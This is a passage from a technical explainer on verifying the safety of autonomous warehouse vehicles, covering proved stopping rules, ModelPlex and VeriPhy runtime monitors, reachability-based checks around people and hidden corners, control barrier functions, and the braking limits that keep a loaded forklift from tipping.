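| Passive friendly | It is at rest before any contact and leaves others room to stop | Move no faster than *V*, react within a known time and brake at a known rate |
| Passive orientation | It is at rest before contact with anything that was in view when it chose its path | Move no faster than *V*, and keep clear of the vehicle when outside its view |

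The ISO standard's requirement that a vehicle stop before it touches a stationary person amounts to static safety. Passive safety is stricter, but it still allows a vehicle to stop in a bad place, such as just around a blind corner from a forklift with a human driver. Suppose the forklift travels at up to 3 m/s, its driver takes one second to react, and it brakes at 2 m/s². For passive safety, the example vehicle must begin to brake while the forklift is at least 4.35 metres away. Passive friendly safety adds the 3 metres the forklift covers before its driver reacts and the 2.25 metres it needs to brake, for a total of 9.60 metres. Few warehouse crossings have a clear view that long, so the vehicle would have to approach most of them slowly.

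Passive orientation safety suits vehicles whose sensors don't cover every direction. The vehicle isn't responsible if someone runs into it from behind, but it must be able to stop before its curve takes it outside the region its sensors covered when it chose that curve.

### What the rule costs in speed

The basic rule measures distance in every direction, so a rack beside the vehicle counts as much as one ahead. If the nearest upright is half a metre to the side, the example vehicle may fail the check at speeds over about 1.04 m/s, even though it is driving parallel to the rack. Mitsch and colleagues give similar figures for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds. Its speed limit is 0.61 m/s with a fixed obstacle 25 centimetres away, as in a doorway, and 0.12 m/s if the obstacle could move at 1 m/s.

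They therefore proved a second version that measures how far the obstacle is from the vehicle's path. A fixed rack then doesn't slow the vehicle if the path misses it. A person must be either about 2.8 metres from the vehicle or about 1.8 metres from its path, and many aisles are too narrow for the second option.

The rule also ignores which way a person is walking, since anyone can turn round. A vehicle 2 metres behind a worker who is walking away at 1.6 m/s must slow to about 1.1 m/s, even though the gap would still grow at the vehicle's full speed of 1.5 m/s.

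Another version tests the acceleration that the planner proposes instead of the worst case. At 1.5 m/s, holding that speed requires 0.90 metres of clearance to a fixed rack, and braking gently at 0.5 m/s² requires 0.85 metres. A planner that slows down early enough can keep passing the check and avoid full braking, which is harder on the load.

Another version of the rule gives each obstacle its own maximum speed, for example zero for racks, 1.6 m/s for people and 3 m/s for forklifts. The vehicle can then drive faster near racks, but the check depends on the state estimate to distinguish racks from people and forklifts. If the perception software labels a person standing against a rack as part of the rack, the check uses *V* = 0 and falsely accepts a command because it requires a distance of only 0.95 metres instead of 2.77.

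None of these rules ensures that the vehicle reaches its destination. Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that a robot can get through a crossing, but they had to assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed. If someone leaves a pallet in the crossing, that assumption fails and the robot may wait forever.

### From a proof to a program

A proof about a model covers a real vehicle only as long as the vehicle behaves like the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for turning the proved model into a monitor that checks during operation whether the proof still applies.

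The model can't run on a vehicle because it contains differential equations and leaves choices open, such as "any acceleration up to *A*". So before the vehicle is switched on, a theorem prover derives a formula from the model that contains only arithmetic and comparisons. The formula takes the values from before and after a step, and holds only if the model allows that step. The prover also produces a proof that the formula is correct. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), engineers use these ModelPlex monitors in the same way as those in the Simplex architecture, but the ModelPlex monitors come with a proof and check the whole model as well as the controller's decisions.

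The monitor applies one condition to the command and another to the physics. For the stopping rule, the first condition accepts full braking at any time and standing still if the vehicle has stopped. It accepts any other command only if the acceleration is within the vehicle's limits, the steering matches the speed, and the obstacle is far enough away. It also requires the obstacle's measured speed to be at most *V*.

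The second condition compares what the vehicle has just done with what the model predicted. Real sensor readings never match an equation exactly, so the condition tests only what the proof requires. For a simple robot that can stop almost instantly, it is enough that the remaining distance is at least what the robot could cover in the rest of the cycle.

If a command fails its check, the vehicle has not carried it out yet, and the proof guarantees that the fallback will work. If the physics check fails, the vehicle has already done something the model rules out, and Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee the fallback only if they know a limit on how far the real motion can depart from the model.

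A gap remains between a correct formula and a correct program, because computers round numbers and compilers have bugs. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closed most of this gap with a chain of tools that carries the proof down to machine code. It stores each quantity as a pair of whole numbers, a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding can't hide a violation. If the bounds are too far apart to settle a comparison, the result is "unknown", which the monitor treats as a failure. A compiler that is itself proved correct translates the program.

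The user still has to trust the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), a small parser and the software that solves the arithmetic, none of which has been proved correct. The guarantee also holds only if the planner can't write to the monitor's memory and the sensor drivers report true values. The proofs also assume exact sensor readings. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can't observe their full state.

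Bohrer and colleagues tested VeriPhy on a real robot, the GoPiGo3, which is a small, very simple educational model with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. It started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it. Its laser sensor was accurate to within 3 centimetres, and each cycle took about 0.2 seconds. They tested a correct controller and a deliberately faulty one that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor caught the faulty controller about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. This shows that the generated code runs fast enough on cheap hardware and doesn't raise constant false alarms. But a robot this slow has almost no braking distance, and braking distance is the main difficulty for a loaded forklift.

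### When the floor differs from the model

Suppose oil on the floor limits the example vehicle's braking to 0.75 m/s², half of what the rule assumes. As before, the vehicle drives at 1.5 m/s towards a rack and begins to brake 0.85 metres away. It needs 1.50 metres to stop, so it hits the rack at almost 1 m/s. Every command the monitor accepted complied with the rule. The physics check can detect within a cycle or so that the vehicle is slowing down too little, but its only response is to brake, and the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can.

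If engineers expect the problem, they can use a version of the rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved for brakes that may deliver only a known fraction of their nominal force. If that fraction is one half, the required distance to a fixed rack rises from 0.95 to 1.75 metres. The vehicle then has to keep this distance on dry floors too, unless it can tell when the floor is slippery.

The same thing happens if a person moves faster than *V*. Suppose someone runs towards the vehicle at 3 m/s, and the last command passed when they were just over 2.77 metres away. The vehicle would still be moving at about 0.65 m/s when they collided. Aniculaesei and colleagues designed a monitor for this case. The robot stops if the monitor detects an obstacle moving faster than the maximum speed the designers assumed. For the example vehicle, this would prevent the collision only if the sensors measured the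 runner's speed from more than 4.35 metres away.

### The waypoint experiment

In the 2019 simulations by Bohrer and colleagues, a monitor from VeriPhy checked whether a car followed a series of waypoints. A car counted as safe if it stayed within one metre of the planned path and kept to the speed limits at the waypoints.

The experiments used three tracks built in AirSim, a driving simulator. One had medium turns, one had tight turns and one had wide, fast curves. One controller, called bang-bang, steered only hard left or hard right. Three others drove at different speeds using proportional-derivative (PD) control, which steers more sharply the farther the car is from its path. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The table leaves out the two faster PD controllers.

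| Track | Driver | Average speed | Commands that failed | Physics checks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | Bang-bang | 4.3 m/s | 0.5% | 36.8% |
| Medium turns | Slowest PD | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Medium turns | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Bang-bang | 3.8 m/s | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| Tight turns | Slowest PD | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
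| Fast curves | Bang-bang | Did not finish | – | – |
| Fast curves | Slowest PD | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Fast curves | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The guarantee lapses when a physics check fails, so it applied to only about a third of the PD controller's checks on the fast track. For the other two-thirds, the absence of safety violations is only a simulation result, as it would be for a car without any proof. Bohrer and colleagues write that the guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the PD controllers on the two slower tracks but not of the one on the fast track.

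A physics check could fail even when the car wasn't about to crash, because the model describes an ideal vehicle that follows perfect arcs and the simulated car drifted from them, especially at speed. On the track with tight turns, the fastest PD controller drove only 19% faster than the slowest, but its physics checks failed 11% of the time, compared with 4% for the slowest.

A warehouse vehicle at 1.5 m/s should follow its path more closely than any of these cars, but it also has much less room. A tolerance of one metre would let it hit the racks in most aisles, and with a tolerance of 10 centimetres even small errors would fail the check. The experiment therefore can't predict the failure rate in a warehouse. Even the lowest rate, 4%, would be a nuisance there, because at ten checks a second the vehicle would fail one every 2.5 seconds on average and brake each time.

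Proving the safety theorem took 279 manual interventions, and proving that the car can reach its waypoint took another 589. This work is done once for each model, and the monitor can then be adapted to another vehicle of the same kind by changing the numerical values. In 2019 Bohrer and colleagues were moving the monitors unchanged to a physical vehicle. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work changed the underlying theory to make the method more robust and to cover more kinds of models.

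The waypoint monitor has no information about obstacles. Bohrer and colleagues left them out because collision avoidance requires restrictive assumptions about how obstacles move, and assumed instead that the planner supplies collision-free waypoints. If the planner puts a waypoint inside a rack, the monitor accepts commands to drive there as long as the vehicle stays on the path and within the speed limit. The earlier stopping rule would reject those commands because it compares each one with the measured distance to the rack. A warehouse vehicle that uses the waypoint monitor therefore needs a separate check that its path avoids everything on the floor and any place people could reach by the time the vehicle gets there.

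## Checking everywhere the vehicle and a person could be

A check against moving people has to cover every place they could get to, because nobody can predict which way someone will walk. The reachable set is every position that a vehicle or person could occupy by a given time under stated limits. For a person who walks at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction, it is a circle whose radius grows by 16 centimetres every tenth of a second. According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), engineers traditionally computed these sets at the design stage because they required so much computation, but newer algorithms run in real time on embedded processors. A verifier can therefore compute new sets for every plan.

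### One cycle of the check

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe SARA shield, a verifier for robot arms that work next to people. The same cycle works for a vehicle:

1. The verifier takes the next step of the planner's proposal, for example 0.1 seconds of driving.
2. It attaches a fail-safe trajectory, which leads from the end of that step to a safe standstill.
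3. It divides the time until standstill into short slices and computes the reachable sets of the vehicle and of each person for every slice.
4. It tests whether the vehicle's set overlaps a person's set in any slice.
5. If there is no overlap, the vehicle drives the step. Otherwise, it follows the fail-safe trajectory from the last cycle that passed.

Exact reachable sets are usually impossible to compute, so the verifier uses larger shapes that are certain to contain them. SARA shield uses capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly test whether two of them overlap. It enlarges the person's capsules to allow for measurement errors and delays, and the robot's to allow for small departures from the planned path. Oversized shapes cause needless stops, but the verifier does not accept an unsafe plan as long as the errors stay within their assumed bounds and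 nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s.

Suppose the example vehicle holds 1.5 m/s for the next 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². It stops after 1.1 seconds and 0.90 metres, and in that time a person can cover 1.76 metres. Treating both as points, a person straight ahead must be more than 2.66 metres away. A person level with the vehicle need only be more than 1.51 metres to the side, and a person directly behind it more than 0.86 metres away, because the vehicle is moving away from them. The basic stopping rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved would require nearly the same distance in all three directions. Because the verifier compares the sets one time slice at a time, it can also accept a plan that crosses a spot before anyone could reach it.

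### Why the old fallback still works

Suppose a person is standing 2.80 metres ahead. The first step passes the check, and 0.1 seconds later the gap is 2.65 metres. The planner again proposes to hold the speed, but this time the check fails by a centimetre. The vehicle then starts the fail-safe trajectory that it verified one cycle earlier, which begins at the vehicle's current position.

The existing fail-safe trajectory is still safe, whatever the person has done since it was verified, because the verifier tested it against everywhere the person could be at any time until the vehicle stops. If the next proposal passes, the vehicle also receives a new fail-safe trajectory; otherwise it keeps the old one. Safety therefore carries over from each cycle to the next, as it does with the stopping rule.

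The vehicle doesn't have to complete the stop. After 0.1 seconds of braking, it has slowed to 1.35 m/s and the gap is about 2.51 metres. Holding 1.35 m/s requires a gap of 2.34 metres, so the verifier can accept a new plan at that speed.

### A plan can be free of collisions and still unsafe

A plan can end with the vehicle too close to a wall to stop, like the car that Hobbs and colleagues describe. If the example vehicle's plan ends at 1.5 m/s, half a metre from the wall of a dead-end aisle, the vehicle cannot stop in time because it needs 0.75 metres. A check of the plan alone would still pass it.

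An inevitable collision state is one that eventually leads to a collision whatever the robot does. In *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), a safety filter does not allow the robot to enter any such state. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) applies the idea to robots among pedestrians and equates avoiding these states with passive safety.

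A verifier can prove that a collision is avoidable by finding one safe continuation, but to prove that it is inevitable, it would have to rule out every possible continuation, and there are far too many to try. A full check therefore needs a fallback, a continuation that the verifier can test for safety. In open space, braking along the planned path usually works. Near a crossing it may not, because a vehicle that stops there may block a forklift, and the only safe continuation may be to clear the crossing first. Finding a safe fallback is a planning problem, so the verifier must either do some planning itself or get the fallback from elsewhere.

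### Making the planner supply the fallback

Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, give this job to the planner. Their software for automated cars has a separate component for each behaviour, such as lane following or lane changing. Each component must output two trajectories, an intended one and a fail-safe one. The verifier then checks whether the fail-safe trajectory avoids everywhere other road users could be.

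The fallback is evidence that the plan leaves the vehicle a way to avoid a collision. The verifier doesn't have to assume the fallback is safe, because it can test it like any other trajectory. It also has to test whether the vehicle can carry out the fallback, since a planner could otherwise get a plan accepted with a fallback that requires braking at 5 m/s². With these checks, a poor fallback can delay the vehicle but doesn't cause a collision. The verifier should store the last accepted fallback, because the planner can't supply one if its software has crashed.

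To test the arrangement in simulation, Spieker and colleagues deliberately made the lane-change component too optimistic. Without verification, the car began to change lanes at 1.9 seconds, although another car was approaching fast from behind, and the two cars collided at 5.3 seconds. With verification, the lane change failed the check and the software chose its next option, staying in the lane. The car slowed down and changed lanes after the other car had passed.

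A plain reachability check offers no alternative when it rejects a trajectory, according to the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Spieker and colleagues' system takes alternatives from its other components, so it can respond to a rejection without stopping. If none of the alternatives passes, the car can continue its last manoeuvre, then switch to the fail-safe trajectory, and finally make an emergency stop. The emergency stop is not verified because no other fallback remains, so it has to be very simple and reliable. *SanDRA* (2025), which applies a similar check to the output of a language-model planner, computes its fail-safe solutions in parallel with the main check.

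Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, go further and build the stop into every plan. In each plan made by their method, reachability-based trajectory design, the robot drives along an arc for half a second, brakes, and then stands still. A pair of numbers, *k*, describes the whole plan by setting the robot's speed and how tightly it turns.

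With so few numbers, most of the computation can be done before the robot runs. This computation produces a function *w*(*t*, *x*, *k*) that is at least 1 at every position *x* where a robot on plan *k* could be at time *t*, including when it drifts off its path. While the robot drives, the planner represents each obstacle's predicted outline by a finite set of points, close enough together that the robot can't slip between them. A plan is acceptable if *w* is below 1 at every one of these points. The planner searches for the best acceptable plan, and if it finds none within half a second, the robot carries out the stop at the end of its previous plan.

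The robot also has to detect obstacles early enough. If *t*<sub>f</sub> is the duration of a plan including the stop, *τ* the planning time, *v*<sub>rel</sub> the highest closing speed and *e* the error in the robot's estimated position, its sensors need a range of at least

(*t*<sub>f</sub> + *τ*)*v*<sub>rel</sub> + 2*e*

For the example vehicle and a person walking towards it, the closing speed is 3.1 m/s. With 0.5 seconds of planning time and an error of 10 centimetres, the vehicle needs a range of 6.4 metres. If it plans in 0.1 seconds, 3.92 metres is enough.

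In simulation, Vaskov and colleagues compared their method with a state lattice planner, which chooses from a grid of prepared paths. They used a Segway robot and a small electric vehicle, and ran 1,000 trials on the Segway with one to ten moving boxes in its way. They counted a collision as the robot's fault if the robot was moving when it happened.

| Robot | Planner | At-fault collisions | Trials that reached the goal | Average speed |
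|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segway | Reachability-based | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.17 m/s |
| Segway | State lattice | 7.6% | 92.4% | 1.37 m/s |
| Electric vehicle | Reachability-based | 0.0% | 90.7% | 2.18 m/s |
| Electric vehicle | State lattice | 17.2% | 77.3% | 2.87 m/s |

The lattice planner also included a braking manoeuvre in each plan and kept extra distance from obstacles, 2.77 metres for the electric vehicle. It still collided because the robots didn't follow their planned paths exactly and its safety distance didn't provably cover the difference. A fallback is therefore good evidence of safety only if the check allows for how accurately the vehicle can follow it. The zeros in the table depend on correctly predicting where the boxes would go and, in these simulations, on knowing the robot's position perfectly. Vaskov and colleagues also ran the method on both real robots, but with virtual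 moving obstacles.

### A person behind the end of a rack

The argument for the old fallback depends on the verifier having accounted for everyone nearby. Suppose the example vehicle is one metre wide and drives at 1.5 m/s down the middle of a two-metre aisle towards a cross aisle. A person is standing in the cross aisle, just behind the end of the rack, where the vehicle's sensors can't detect them. If the verifier checks for collisions only with people the sensors have detected, every step passes. When the vehicle is half a metre from the corner, the person steps out, and the vehicle hits them at about 1.1 m/s.

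*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes a verifier for road cars that assumes hidden road users are always present. It finds where the sensors' view ends and places a virtual obstacle at every edge that could hide a relevant road user. Each obstacle has a range of possible positions, speeds and directions. The reachable set covers everywhere such an obstacle could be, and a plan passes only if it avoids the whole set. *OA-MPC* (2022) applies the same idea to pedestrians, enclosing everyone who might be in a hidden area in a capsule that grows with time.

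For the aisle end, the verifier puts a virtual person at the corner, half a metre to the side of the strip of floor that the vehicle will drive over. This person may walk in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s and reaches the strip in 0.31 seconds. As before, the vehicle must be able to drive for 0.1 seconds and then stop before the person could touch it. This limits its speed as it approaches, assuming its sensors are at the front:

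| Distance from the front of the vehicle to the corner | Highest speed that passes |
|---|---|
| 2.59 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.55 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.08 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.61 m | 0.5 m/s |
| At the corner | 0.32 m/s |

At the corner, the sensors can see along the cross aisle in both directions. If nobody is there, the virtual person disappears and the vehicle can speed up again. The vehicle loses about three seconds at every such corner compared with driving through at full speed, even if nobody has been nearby all day.

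The planner can reduce the delay by keeping farther from the corner. With one metre between the corner and the strip, the vehicle could pass at 0.79 m/s, although this requires a wider aisle. But a verifier that only accepts or rejects plans would keep rejecting fast plans until the planner happened to propose a wider path or a lower speed. Response time also strongly affects the speed limit at the corner, which drops from 0.32 to 0.17 m/s if the vehicle needs 0.2 seconds to react instead of 0.1.

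Orzechowski and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations of real junctions. At one junction, a container blocked the car's view of a main road until the car was about two metres away. Without virtual obstacles, the car approached at its desired 9 m/s and detected another car too late to avoid a crash on its own. With virtual obstacles, it slowed down before it could see the other car and stopped to give way. If no car had come, it could have continued after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

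The simulated sensor was perfect within 50 metres, and the method relies on a map to determine which edges matter. It also treats every hidden area the same way. In one simulation, a passing car blocked the view of a lane that had been partly visible a moment before, and the verifier did not use that earlier view. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest tracking hidden areas over time. A warehouse vehicle that did this could rule out people in hidden areas they could only have reached by crossing floor it had just seen empty.

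### How long the check takes

The verifier has to finish within each 0.1-second cycle. Thumm and colleagues measured an average of 0.41 milliseconds per check for SARA shield on a single thread of a laptop processor. A simpler version, which requires the robot arm to stop before any contact, took 0.15 milliseconds. A vehicle on a flat floor has a simpler shape than an arm with many joints, so a similar check for a few people nearby should easily fit into its cycle.

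A verifier's average computation time doesn't show whether it will always finish in time. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) describes a motion-planning supervisor built at the Technical University of Munich with this problem in mind. The planner runs on a powerful computer with an ordinary operating system, and the supervisor runs on a separate small processor with a real-time operating system, which guarantees that tasks run on schedule. The supervisor receives only the planner's trajectories, with no information about how the planner works.

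It tests whether each trajectory stays within the car's limits on acceleration, curvature and turning rate, and calculates how far it departs from the desired route and speed. It also has a timing check. If *t* is the current time and *t*<sub>recv</sub> the time at which the last valid trajectory arrived, the supervisor requires

*t* − *t*<sub>recv</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>max</sub>

If the planner takes longer than *T*<sub>max</sub>, the supervisor issues a negative verdict, as it would for an unsafe plan. A late plan can be just as dangerous, because the vehicle meanwhile keeps following a plan based on outdated information.

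In a series of 800 evaluations, the small processor took 1.10 milliseconds on average and 1.20 at most. A desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest evaluation took 1.53, about nine times its average. The small processor is the better choice for a verifier because engineers can plan around its worst case. Messages between the two computers arrived less regularly, a problem Moller and colleagues still have to solve.

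The prototype doesn't yet check for obstacles because its processor was too weak to run a reachability check, so the supervisor would accept a smooth trajectory into a wall. In tests on recorded trajectories with artificial gaps between them, the supervisor detected the gaps and logged warnings, but it had no fallback to trigger. The 1.10 milliseconds shows that a small processor can check a vehicle's physical limits on time, but it doesn't include collision checking.

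At the other extreme, He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, needed about 2.5 seconds for each state of the robot and 3.8 minutes for a whole trajectory, using ten processor threads. They were checking a planner rather than an individual plan. The planner was a neural network that turned laser readings into speed commands, and they computed every command it could give if the readings were slightly wrong. They used a very small network to make the computation feasible, and they ran the check after training, without intending it for use on a moving robot.

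| Check | What the computer works out | Time | Distance the example vehicle covers at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA shield | Where arm and person could be, and how hard a contact could be | 0.41 ms | 0.6 mm |
| Munich supervisor | Whether the car can drive the trajectory (no obstacles) | 1.10 ms | 1.7 mm |
| Reachability-based trajectory design | The best plan that avoids all predicted obstacles | Up to 500 ms | 75 cm |
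| He and colleagues | All commands a neural network could give in one state | 2.5 s | 3.75 m |

A runtime verifier avoids the slowest calculation because it receives the command and doesn't have to work out what the network might have proposed.

The results of He and colleagues also show why a check needs a fallback. For each state, they simulated nine of the possible commands for one control interval and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. When they moved their best planner from simulation to a real robot, the share of safe states stayed almost the same, at 99.1% and 99.2%, but the share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 1.7% to 8.0%. Sensor noise and delays in the real robot probably explain much of the increase. The share of safe states may not have reflected it because the test covered only one interval, and a robot can pass such a test when it is already too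 close to stop. He and colleagues point out that their test doesn't prove that the robot's motion as a whole is safe.

### Correcting a command instead of refusing it

A control barrier function gives each state a number, *B*, that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The safety filter allows *B* to fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero. In its simplest form, the condition is

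d*B*/d*t* ≥ −*γB*

where the engineer chooses the constant *γ*. The function is valid only if every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition.

The stopping invariant can serve as an example. For a vehicle that approaches a rack at speed *v*, let *B* be the distance left over after full braking, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). Under full braking *B* stays constant, so the condition always holds. For any other acceleration *a*, the condition becomes

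*a* ≤ *b*(*γB*/*v* − 1)

Suppose *γ* is 1 per second and the planner commands a steady 1.5 m/s. The filter doesn't change the command until the rack is 2.25 metres away. If the vehicle were still moving at 1.5 m/s, the filter would make it brake at 0.5 m/s² at 1.75 metres and fully at 0.75 metres. A check that only accepts or rejects commands would let the vehicle hold its speed until 0.90 metres and then order full braking. The filter is gentler on the load but intervenes much earlier. With a *γ* of 5, it wouldn't intervene until 1.05 metres, but the vehicle would then have to brake much harder.

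In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) used control barrier functions on real mobile robots. They trained neural networks to compute *B*, using about 10 minutes of driving data for each type of robot and 30 minutes of data from two pedestrians. With a top speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot has 35 candidate commands, one for each combination of five speeds and seven turning rates. It predicts where each command would lead, discards those that would give *B* an unsafe value and picks the remaining one that best serves its goal. Unlike a typical barrier filter, this method doesn't make the smallest possible adjustment to a command, but the robot doesn't have to stop whenever its first choice is unsafe.

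In the first experiments, one to three robots drove to their goals past fixed obstacles or pedestrians, ten times in each setting, without hitting anything. In the hardest single-robot test, with two pedestrians and a top speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot averaged 1.37 m/s and kept 1.14 metres away. At a top speed of 0.5 m/s, it kept 0.92 metres away. It kept more distance at the higher speed partly because the pedestrians also walked faster in those tests.

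Farrell and colleagues then simulated warehouse work, with robots travelling between charging stations, pickup points and drop-off points. Adding two pedestrians reduced the average speed of two fast robots only from 1.07 to 1.03 m/s, but detours lengthened their paths by 19%, from 15.67 to 18.62 metres. The smallest clearance in any of these runs was 0.71 metres, just above the 0.7 metres that the robots had learned to treat as the limit.

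These are good results for throughput, but the evidence for safety is weaker than for the reachability methods. A network that has learned *B* from data may be wrong in situations the data don't cover, such as a person running or crouching. Motion-capture cameras around the test area gave the robots everyone's position, so nobody was hidden from them behind a rack. The study also didn't include a verifier that only accepts or rejects plans, so it doesn't show how much time the corrections saved.

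A filter that corrects commands still needs a fallback. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, point out that a robot near a hidden area can reach a state where no command avoids a person who suddenly appears. Their filter therefore tests a backup manoeuvre against everywhere hidden people could be, then changes the planner's command as little as possible. It runs within milliseconds, and they have tested it on real robots.

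### What caution costs

A vehicle that never moves passes every check, so a collision rate means little without a measure of work done. In simulations by Vaskov and colleagues, the electric vehicle caused no collisions but failed to reach its goal in 9.3% of trials. It couldn't reverse or turn on the spot, and obstacles sometimes trapped it. A trapped forklift would block the aisle until someone moved it or the obstacle.

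Thumm and colleagues measured more directly how much safety systems limit a robot's movement. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary robot arm. They then simulated how much of its normal movement the arm could complete next to these people under different safety systems.

| Safety system | Share of normal movement completed |
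|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Stop only if the reachable sets overlap | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, which allows contact too gentle to injure | 92.6% |

All three systems are provably safe under the same assumptions about people. The first resembles a scanner with a single protective field. The second also prevents all contact while the arm is moving, but it let the arm complete almost nine times as much of its movement as the first did. Most of the first system's stops were therefore unnecessary.

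A vehicle can't use the last improvement. SARA shield allows 1.6 joules for a blunt contact with the chest, and a one-tonne vehicle has that much energy at about 6 centimetres per second, so it has to be almost stopped before it touches anyone. The middle row is the better guide, but a vehicle would probably lose less than 41% of its movement, because people in an aisle are usually farther from a vehicle than these people were from the arm.

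Engineers can make a reachability check less cautious by assuming a narrower range of human movement. If the assumed walking speed drops from 1.6 to 1.0 m/s, the example vehicle needs to keep only 2.00 metres from a person ahead, instead of 2.66. But many people walk faster than 1.0 m/s, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

The choice of fallback affects the distance even more. Orzechowski and colleagues planned their fail-safe stops at 4 m/s², half of what the car could manage, as a compromise between comfort and speed. A gentler stop takes longer, so the reachable sets grow larger and more plans fail verification. If the example vehicle's fail-safe trajectory brakes at 0.75 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s², the stop is easier on the load, but from full speed it takes 2.1 seconds and 1.65 metres. A person can walk 3.36 metres in that time, so the vehicle has to keep 5.01 metres from anyone ahead,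 almost twice as far as before.

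## Stability: when braking can tip a loaded forklift

A forklift that carries a load high on its mast has to brake gently, because hard braking can tip it over forwards. A verifier that commands full braking whenever a plan fails its check can therefore cause an accident.

### Why the rear wheels lift

A vehicle's support polygon is the area of floor enclosed by straight lines between its outermost points of support. A counterbalance forklift carries its load in front of the front wheels and balances it with a heavy weight at the back. *Analysis of the Dynamic Behavior of a Counterbalance Forklift Truck* (Pinelli, Giovannucci and Martini, 2021) explains that such a forklift has four wheels but rests on three points: the two front wheels and the pivot in the middle of the rear axle. Its support polygon is therefore a triangle.

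Suppose the example vehicle is a forklift of this kind. It weighs 3,000 kg, and with the mast raised its centre of gravity is 0.6 metres behind the front axle and 1.0 metre above the floor. It carries a 1,000 kg load whose centre of gravity is 1.0 metre in front of the axle and 5.8 metres up. The combined centre of gravity is the average of the two positions, weighted by mass:

*x* = (3,000 × 0.6 − 1,000 × 1.0)/4,000 = 0.2 m behind the front axle

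*h* = (3,000 × 1.0 + 1,000 × 5.8)/4,000 = 2.2 m above the floor

If the total mass is *m*, gravity holds the rear wheels down with a turning moment of *mgx* about the front axle. When the vehicle brakes at a rate *a*, the braking force acts at the floor, 2.2 metres below the centre of gravity, and produces a moment *mah* that turns the vehicle forwards. The rear wheels lift when the second moment exceeds the first. The mass cancels out, and the limit is

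*a* = *gx*/*h*

For the raised load, the limit is 9.81 × 0.2/2.2, or 0.89 m/s². Lowering the load until the combined centre of gravity is at 0.65 metres raises the limit to 3.0 m/s². The brakes can deliver at least 1.5 m/s² in both cases, which is safe with the load lowered but exceeds the limit when it is raised.

*Stability Constrained Mobile Manipulation Planning on Rough Terrain* (Song and Sharf, 2021) points out that a vehicle whose wheels have lifted doesn't always fall over. This forklift would, according to a rough calculation that treats it and its load as two point masses. When it brakes from 1.5 m/s at 1.5 m/s², it is leaning forwards by almost 5 degrees by the time it stops, and it is still rotating fast enough to pass its balance point at 5.2 degrees. The controller would have had to release the brakes during the stop to get the rear wheels back on the floor.

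### Turning, and moving the forks

On a curve of radius *r*, a forklift moving at speed *v* has a sideways acceleration *a* = *v*²/*r*. The limit is again *gx*/*h*, but *x* is now the sideways distance from the centre of gravity to the edge of the triangle. If the front wheels are 1.0 metre apart and the pivot is 1.5 metres behind them, this distance is 0.43 metres, and the limit with the load raised is 1.93 m/s². At 1.5 m/s the forklift can't safely take a curve with a radius of less than about 1.2 metres.

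Braking, turning and lifting often happen together, and engineers combine them by calculating the zero-moment point (ZMP). This is the point on the floor through which the combined effect of gravity and acceleration passes. At rest on a level floor, it lies directly below the centre of gravity. The vehicle is stable while the ZMP is inside the support polygon. Song and Sharf calculate it by adding up all the parts of the machine. On a level floor, its distance behind the front axle is

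*x*<sub>zmp</sub> = Σ*m*<sub>i</sub>[(*g* + *c*<sub>i</sub>)*x*<sub>i</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub>] / Σ*m*<sub>i</sub>(*g* + *c*<sub>i</sub>)

where part *i* has mass *m*<sub>i</sub>, lies *x*<sub>i</sub> behind the axle and *z*<sub>i</sub> above the floor, slows down at *a*<sub>i</sub> and accelerates upwards at *c*<sub>i</sub>. A matching formula gives the sideways position. Braking at 0.5 m/s² moves the example forklift's ZMP 11 centimetres forwards and leaves 9 centimetres to the tipping edge.

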